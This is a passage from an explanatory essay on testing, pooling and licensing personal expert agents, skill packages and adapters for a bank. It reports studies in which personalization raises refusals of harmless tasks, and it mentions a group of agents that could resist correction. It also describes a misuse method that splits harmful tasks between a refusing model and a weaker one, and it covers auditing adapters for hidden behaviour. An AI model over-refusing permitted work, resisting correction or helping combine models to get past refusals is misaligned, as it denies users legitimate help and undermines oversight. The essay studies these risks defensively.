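Text can do harm too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), agents with innocent personal memories complied with most kinds of harmful request more often than agents without them. Agents that stored detailed episodes got much worse, while one that kept more abstract notes changed least, which gives the consultancy another reason to take notes instead of messages. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models told to play a persona at first followed more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. Some newer models err towards caution. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a short description of the user raised Claude Opus 4.5's refusals of harmless tasks from 27.8% to 38.1%.

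Text has the advantage that the recipient can read it. If Mira's package tells the agent to check contractors' code twice, someone at the bank can ask why and delete the line. In an adapter, the same bias would show up only as slightly harsher comments on some people's work, and the bank might not notice it for a year. But a reader can miss a bias that comes from what the package leaves out, and a prejudice the reader shares will look like common sense.

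A model's weights can reveal some of what it has learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow training can reveal the subject and format of the training texts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden preferences from the adapter's weights alone. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) attaches a second adapter that makes a model describe what it has learned. This method beat every other on AuditBench, a test of finding hidden behaviour.

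These methods still fall well short of showing everything an adapter has learned. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an exercise in which expert auditors classified only one of five models correctly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that inspection tools built for a base model may miss what an adapter adds. An inspector might learn that Mira's adapter was trained on code reviews without learning that she was hard on contractors.

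### Testing a copy before and after installing it

A recipient should always compare the copy with the same base model without Mira's material. Otherwise the recipient can't tell her influence from faults the model already had.

| Test before installation | Result that should worry the recipient |
|---|---|
| Check that the adapter names the exact base model, and compare file fingerprints | Any mismatch, even between neighbouring versions |
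| Read every text file, looking for judgements about people | A rule that nobody can justify |
| Send both versions clearly harmful requests | The copy refuses fewer |
| Send both versions harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to stop a program from killing another | The copy refuses more |
| Submit the same code under different authors' names | The comments change with the name |
| Defend a wrong answer firmly | The copy gives way more often than the base model |
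| Repeat the tests in the style of Mira's records | Faults that ordinary wording didn't reveal |

A necessary first check is whether the adapter was made for the base model it will be applied to. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an adapter made for Llama 3 that was about to be applied to Llama 3.1. Only the label naming its base model revealed the mistake, which short behavioural tests had not detected.

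The last row follows from work by Dubiński and colleagues. The consultancy should write some of its harmful and misleading requests as client emails or review comments, using the layout and phrases common in Mira's archive. Mira would have to describe that style or supply a few examples, since a buyer who never sees the messages can't guess it.

The number of tests matters as well. Suppose the base model wrongly helps with 10 of 300 harmful requests and the copy helps with 39. By the formula of Domingues and colleagues, the shift is

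(39 − 10) / (300 − 10) = 0.1

which is a good reason to send the adapter back. If the copy had failed none of the 300, its true failure rate would probably be under 1%, because a copy that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 requests without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That holds only for requests like those in the test. Answers also vary from run to run, so the recipient should repeat the whole set several times. If Mira retrains the adapter on identical data, it needs testing again. Fraser and colleagues found that one model's rate of unsafe answers could come out at 73% or 82% depending only on the random numbers used in training.

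People can only write tests for changes they have thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their program gives two versions of a model the same prompts, looks for consistent differences and describes them in plain language, with a statistical check on each. It might show that the copy mentions cost more often, and the consultancy could then decide whether that difference reflected Mira's good sense or was a fault.

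After installation, the copy should start on work that a person checks anyway. The bank could run Mira's reviewer alongside its old one for a month and look at every case where they disagree. It should rerun all the tests whenever somebody corrects the package, changes the base model or adds another person's adapter. It also helps to keep the plain base model available. If the copy gives a strange answer, an engineer can send the same request to the base model and see whether Mira's material caused it.

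With hosted access, the consultancy can run most of these tests through the service, but it needs Mira to provide the plain base model for comparison and report every change. The licence should specify what happens if a later test fails, since a faulty adapter has to be removed until Mira retrains it.

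## What happens when many people's agents are pooled

Suppose the bank likes Mira's reviewer and licenses the agents of nine other engineers. It then has to decide how to combine them. Pooling can give the bank abilities that no single agent has, but it can also spread one engineer's mistake to every review. Agents that are safe separately may also not be safe together.

| Way of pooling | What the pool combines | Does it need one base model? | How to remove one person later |
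|---|---|---|---|
| Library of skill packages | Text files that one agent loads as needed | No | Delete her package |
| Shared memory store | Records that every agent can search | No, but it needs one embedding model | Delete her records and any notes drawn from them |
| Routing among adapters | Separate adapters, with a program that chooses between them | Yes | Take out her adapter |
| Merging | One set of weights | Yes | Merge again without her |
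| Team of agents | Only the messages the agents send each other | No | Stop calling her agent |

### Libraries of skill packages

The simplest pool is a folder of packages, like the public gallery of Zhou and colleagues. A large library of pooled know-how can help an agent a great deal. The 5,000 skills in *Repo-To-Skill* more than doubled an agent's score on one machine-learning benchmark and raised its scores on two others, FrontierCS and PassNet, by 9.2% and 14.0%. Those skills came from software repositories, so the results don't show what pooled experts can do.

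Agents already do worse when they have to choose their own packages, and the choice gets harder as a library grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Agents chose well until the library reached a certain size, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Similar descriptions caused much of the difficulty. The bank could have the same problem, since all ten of its packages might be described as "reviews code for security faults". In *SkillZip* (2026), one search method picked a similar but wrong skill 8.5% of the time from a library of 200 skills and 48.2% of the time from a library of 100,000.

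The limit depends on the model. In *SkillCoach* (2026), one model began to choose noticeably worse after about 26 irrelevant skills, and another only after about 194. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that agents with 10 to 30 packages installed more often used no package than the wrong one. The extra packages in that test were random, so few would have resembled the right one, whereas the bank's packages would resemble each other closely.

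Li's remedy is to have the agent choose a category first and then a skill within it. The bank could file its packages under payments, logins and encryption, and combine any that overlap.

An agent can also do worse because of a package it never opens. *The Regression Tax* compared agents with and without skill libraries in nearly 6,000 runs of office tasks. The libraries fixed 553 failures but broke 324 tasks that the agents had solved without them. The researchers examined 81 of the broken tasks, all questions about financial documents. In 59, a package's procedure led the agent to misread the documents, for example by using the wrong table. In 14, the agent hadn't opened any package, and the package descriptions in its prompt seem to have changed its behaviour. Adding a tenth engineer's package could therefore spoil reviews that have nothing to do with that engineer.

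The bank would need to test each engineer's package before admitting it to the library and give somebody the job of removing old ones. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites a system whose pass rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the step that checked new skills. *SkillOps* (2026) simulated a neglected library of 2,000 skills, up to 90% of them duplicated or broken. An agent that filtered and repaired the library still succeeded 80.5% of the time, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next-best method.

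### Shared memory stores

If the ten engineers pool their records, any agent can look up any engineer's experience. But a search returns only a few records. Suppose it returns four, and eight engineers have each written a note about the same login failure. The results could be four nearly identical notes, without the note that explains the repair.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat such clutter as a kind of pollution, because an agent that adds redundant notes makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. They propose a fee for adding a record, high if the record is 95% redundant and low if it is new and verifiable. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that some repetition is useful. Eight independent reports of one failure are good evidence that the failure matters, so the bank might do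 better to keep one note that names all eight sources.

A shared store also makes a bad record more dangerous, because every agent that finds it may act on it. And it gives nine more engineers' agents access to clients' messages, which the clients never agreed to. These risks give the bank good reason to pool rules first, and then only the records it owns.

### Routing and merging adapters

With routing, a program picks an adapter for each request, perhaps Mira's for payment code and a colleague's for encryption. Merging combines the adapters permanently:

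θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, θᵢ is the weights after training on person *i*, and τᵢ is the difference, θᵢ − θ₀. For an adapter, τᵢ is the product B · A. λᵢ sets how strongly person *i* counts. An adapter fits only its own base model, so all the τᵢ have to start from the same θ₀.

Merging can cancel what made each person useful. Suppose Mira's training raises a certain weight by 0.04 and a colleague's lowers it by 0.03. With λ = 0.5 for both, the merged weight rises by

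0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.005

and little remains of either change. Routing avoids this, but it fails if the program picks the wrong adapter.

Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) combined the two methods in *Personalized Pieces*. They sorted users into 50 groups by their histories and trained an adapter for the most active user in each group. They cut each adapter into pieces, one for each part of the model it corrects, and trained a small "gate" for each piece to recognize the kind of text that piece suited. To build a new user's adapter without training it, their program runs the user's history through the model, picks the pieces whose gates best match it and adds them together, weighted by how well they match.

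In tests on 100 users, the model correctly predicted which tag a user would give a film 34.0% of the time without personal material, 41.0% with borrowed pieces and 46.3% with a private adapter trained on that user. Borrowing a whole adapter from a similar user gave 33.6%, no better than using no personal material. On the other five tasks, the borrowed pieces did about as well as a private adapter or better. They also needed about a thirty-eighth as much storage.

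Performance held up when people shared only 20% of their pieces. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to protect privacy. Sharing less presumably exposes less, but the experiment didn't measure what an attacker could extract from the shared pieces. Tan and colleagues also warn that bias in one user's data could spread through the pool.

*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) merges the adapters of the two people most similar to a new user, then trains a small extra adapter on the new user's own texts. In tests on people with short histories, this method predicted 44.4% of film tags correctly, compared with 41.7% for private adapters and 36.1% for borrowed pieces.

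*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reported a different order, using different people and an older base model. Private adapters reached 61.9%, merged adapters 52.6% and borrowed pieces 50.3%. One likely reason is the amount of data per person, since Tan and colleagues had found that borrowing helped most when a user had fewer than 20 past items. Mira has ten years of records, so she has little reason to borrow.

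That paper also measured how much users' personal adapters have in common. A set of 32 directions of change taken from some users' adapters, 0.8% of the possible ones, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. The paper's system, LINEUP, therefore trains one set of components for everybody and keeps only eight numbers for each person. It predicted 64.5% of the film tags correctly. A version that used randomly chosen components did far worse than one that chose them based on the user's history, so a pooled system still needs information about each user.

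All these tests involve things like film tags, product ratings and headlines. They say little about whether ten engineers' judgement would survive a merger.

### Ten tries at one problem

The bank could also leave the agents separate and give them all the same problem. Suppose each has a 30% chance of repairing a difficult fault, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

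1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The bank benefits from this 97% only if it can tell which repair works. If it picks one at random, its chance is still 30%. A majority vote is worse, because the chance that six or more of the ten agents are right is less than 5%. With good automatic tests, the bank could get close to 97%. If the tests pass every correct repair but also one in ten of the wrong ones, and the bank picks at random from those that pass, its chance is about 80%.

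Shared errors lower the figure even with perfect tests. Suppose that half of all such faults involve something none of the agents understands, and that each agent repairs the other half 60% of the time. Each still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but the group's chance is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.50

Ten agents that share a base model and a package are probably closer to this case than to the first. Using packages from ten engineers should add some variety, but the base model's blind spots will remain unless one of the packages happens to cover them.

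### A task that needs five specialists

A group can also succeed by dividing the work. Suppose a hospital wants to check a new payment system, and the job takes knowledge of payment software, medical devices, encryption, data protection law and hospital billing. Each of five agents has a 90% chance of handling its own subject correctly and a 10% chance with each of the others. An agent working alone completes the whole job with probability

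0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009

or about once in 11,000 attempts. If each agent does its own part, the chance is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Handing work over lowers the group's chance of success. If each of four handovers has a 5% chance of losing something essential, that chance falls to about 48%.

One agent with all five packages might avoid the handovers. In three standard tests using GPT-4o mini, Li replaced small teams of agents with a single agent that had the same skills. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points, while the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time on average. The tasks were short and needed few skills, so these savings may not carry over to the hospital.

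Li also says that such a replacement can't be exact, and a team is still necessary, when the team's members hold private information, argue opposing sides, run on different models or have to make independent attempts. Of these conditions, private information matters most for personal agents. If Mira hosts her agent and won't hand over its notes, the hospital can consult the agent but can't load them into a single model.

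### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has warned since 2023 that digital minds can share what they learn far faster than people can. Thousands of identical copies can each study something different and then combine the changes in their weights, so that every copy gains what any of them has learned. People have to explain things to one another in sentences.

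This applies better to a company that trains many copies of one model together than to the bank's ten engineers. Copies that keep exchanging their changes during training stay similar, but adapters trained separately on different people may change the same weights in opposite directions, as in the merging example.

A skill library gives the bank a slower version of what Hinton describes. If one agent learns from an attack on Monday and adds a rule to the library, every agent that loads the rule can use it on Tuesday, and a wrong rule spreads just as fast as a correct one.

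### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea of a group with complementary skills to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of agents that each fall short of it. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the work and writes the report. Most safety research assumes instead that a single company will build AGI and can test it before release.

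Such a network might have no developer responsible for the whole and no release date. It could grow slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody connects existing agents with a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve, across enough subjects to count as general. The hospital's five agents would meet the first part of that test, but they cover far too few subjects to count as general.

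The paper argues for this possibility without testing it, and some of its premises are dated. In December 2025, it put the limit for most models at software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more plausible that a single system will get there first. The economic argument holds up better, because companies will still prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model if the specialist is good enough.

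Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in patchworks, because overseers can record and block messages between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one model. This helps only if the messages pass through a monitored system, which a firm that runs its agents privately may not provide.

### Safe parts and harmful combinations

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that checking that each agent is safe does not establish that the whole system is. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found experimental evidence for this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that often doesn't. The capable model handled the difficult but harmless parts, and the weaker one did the rest. On one software task, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time,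 although neither exceeded about 3% alone.

The capable model never had to produce anything harmful, so better refusals wouldn't have stopped the misuse. The size of the effect varied, and some of the weaker models succeeded about a quarter of the time without help. Another AI model graded the software results. The models tested date from 2024, but the pairs generally did better with stronger models, so the problem is unlikely to have gone away.

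In a pool, an expert's package could supply the expertise. This matters most in fields where misuse could kill many people. Published theory often isn't enough to do dangerous work, and society is partly protected because few people have the practical experience. Most of these people work in institutions that know who they are and supervise them. A package of their practical judgement could reach unsupervised people, and several packages that each look harmless might together cover much of a dangerous task.

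How much difference this would make is uncertain. Text can't provide manual skill, equipment or materials, and an expert's notes often have gaps. Still, a pool's operator should keep such packages out of open libraries and offer them, if at all, through hosted access to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The operator should also review each customer's questions to all the experts together, because each expert's own records may show only innocent questions.

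### Whether better base models make pooling unnecessary

All of this matters less if base models soon acquire the experts' knowledge. *SkillDuet* (2026) shows how that could happen. It measured the value of a fixed set of written skills while a model was trained on simulated household tasks. The skills raised the success rate by 27.0 percentage points over the first third of training and by 9.6 over the second, then lowered it by 2.0 over the last. This is the most favourable case for this argument, because the model was practising the same tasks the skills covered. *SkillForge* (2026) describes the same pattern as "delayed obsolescence", in which a skill that used to help starts to interfere.

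Results for finished models are more mixed. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills helped every model tested, but generally helped smaller models more than larger ones. In SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points from expert-written packages, while the older Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 in the same agent software. But GPT-5.5, which had the highest score without packages, still gained a lot from them, rising from 51.5% to 67.3%.

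A skill can fail to improve an agent's results because the agent doesn't need it or because it doesn't supply the knowledge the agent lacks. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 49 public software-engineering skills, 39 of which brought no improvement. In 24 of those cases, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. In the other 15, it failed equally often either way, so it still lacked the knowledge it needed. In their own library, after removing tasks too easy to be informative, Wang and colleagues found that a mid-sized open model could do without about 26% of the skills. The results differed between models, so a pool that serves several models shouldn't delete a skill for all of them because one no longer needs it.

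Experts also face competition from machine-written skill packages. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a program that repeatedly improves its own skills. On SkillsBench, an agent passed 60.7% of tasks with those skills, 56.4% with skills curated by people, and 45.5% with none. But rewriting skills without feedback can make them worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote expert skills thirty times without seeing test results. Average accuracy on a logic test fell from 86.2% with the original skill to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. If the bank lets its agents revise the skills in its library, it should keep Mira's original and test every new version against it.

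Agents in a pool may also duplicate each other. *SkillZip*, which removes repeated material from skill libraries, could shrink a library of 100,000 skills by a factor of 4.3 but one of 200 by only 2.3. Ten security reviewers probably overlap even more, because they have learned much the same trade.

The bank can measure the overlap. In the earlier example, Mira's package raised the number of faults caught from 70 to 78. Suppose a second engineer's package would raise it to 77 on its own, but using both packages raises it only to 80. If the bank already has Mira's package, the second one adds two catches instead of seven. A package that describes the quirks of an old payment system might be worth more than either, because no base model could have learned about that system from public text.

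### One expert's mistake in fifty banks

Using many copies of one good expert is also a form of pooling, even if the recipients never deal with each other. Suppose fifty banks each have a different reviewer, and each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of overlooking a certain kind of fault. On average, two or three banks will be exposed, and an attacker has to find out which. If all fifty license Mira's rules, the average stays the same, but there is a 95% chance that none is exposed and a 5% chance that all are. In the second case, an attacker who got into one bank could get into all fifty.

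Different packages don't fully solve this if they run on the same base model. Jones and colleagues cite research from 2022 suggesting that models tend to fail on the same cases, and that using them together makes this worse. A bank that wants an independent second opinion should get it from another expert's agent on another company's model, then check how often the two fail together. If each misses 10 of 100 faults independently, both should miss only about one of the same faults. If both miss the same six, the second reviewer catches only four of the 10 faults the first missed, instead of about nine.

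Copies do make mistakes easier to fix. If Mira knows who holds the copies, she can correct a rule once and send the new version to all fifty banks, whereas fifty independent reviewers would each have to learn the correction separately.

### Know-how in a few firms

A firm that pools the agents of a thousand experts can offer customers answers that no single expert can. It also learns which questions customers ask and which experts they rarely need. It can bargain with each expert separately, which keeps fees low for the same reason as when workers sell their records one by one. In a service built like LINEUP, the shared components would belong to whoever runs the system and the user's trained part would take up 16 bytes, so Mira would have almost nothing to take with her if she left.

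Tomašev and colleagues worry that companies with better systems for coordinating agents will pull ahead of everyone else. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and more closely inspecting groups that seek too much control. One of their reasons is safety, because a very powerful group of agents could resist correction.

However, text is hard to monopolise because anyone can copy a skill package. The public gallery and large open libraries also already compete with private ones. Concentration seems more likely where experts agree to exclusive licences, or where a platform keeps the records and trained components on its own servers. Mira can help prevent it by refusing exclusivity and keeping her original records, but an employee whose firm already holds the records has less choice.

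### Registering copies and testing groups

Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent in a market, including agents created by other agents, have an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering agents as legal objects, each anchored to at least one legal person. Software would check the rules that apply to an agent before it acts, and revoking its registration would end its authority.

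A register of personal agents could list each copy's source person, version, base model, holder and end date. If Mira discovered a dangerous rule in her agent, she could use the register to warn every bank whose copy had that rule. The register would also help her find out who was using her agent after a licence expired.

A register can't list copies that nobody declares, and a text file leaves no trace when someone emails it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Registration would work best where somebody can turn unregistered agents away, such as a payment service or a hospital network. A public list could also reveal where people's agents work and what they know, so most of it should probably be open only to the parties involved and regulators. Requiring registration makes more sense for agents that act in someone's name, handle money or hold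 dangerous knowledge than for harmless checklists, where the effort would outweigh the benefit.

Registration identifies an agent's owner but doesn't show how the agent behaves in a group. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations of models, and to keep testing after release, because a new model from another company can make an old one more dangerous. Nobody can test every combination, since even 20 packages form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The bank should test the team it intends to use, with the same permissions and the same coordinator, and give priority to groups that combine sensitive skills.

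A useful way to test the team is to run each task three ways: with the plain base model, with each agent alone and with the whole team. If the team completes a harmful request that every agent refuses alone, that is a reason to stop. The bank should also remove one member at a time to see whose mistakes the others catch and whose they repeat. Tomašev and colleagues would add automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or halt a group when its activity suddenly changes. These could interrupt legitimate work during a busy week, so someone at the bank needs the authority to restart the team after finding out what happened.
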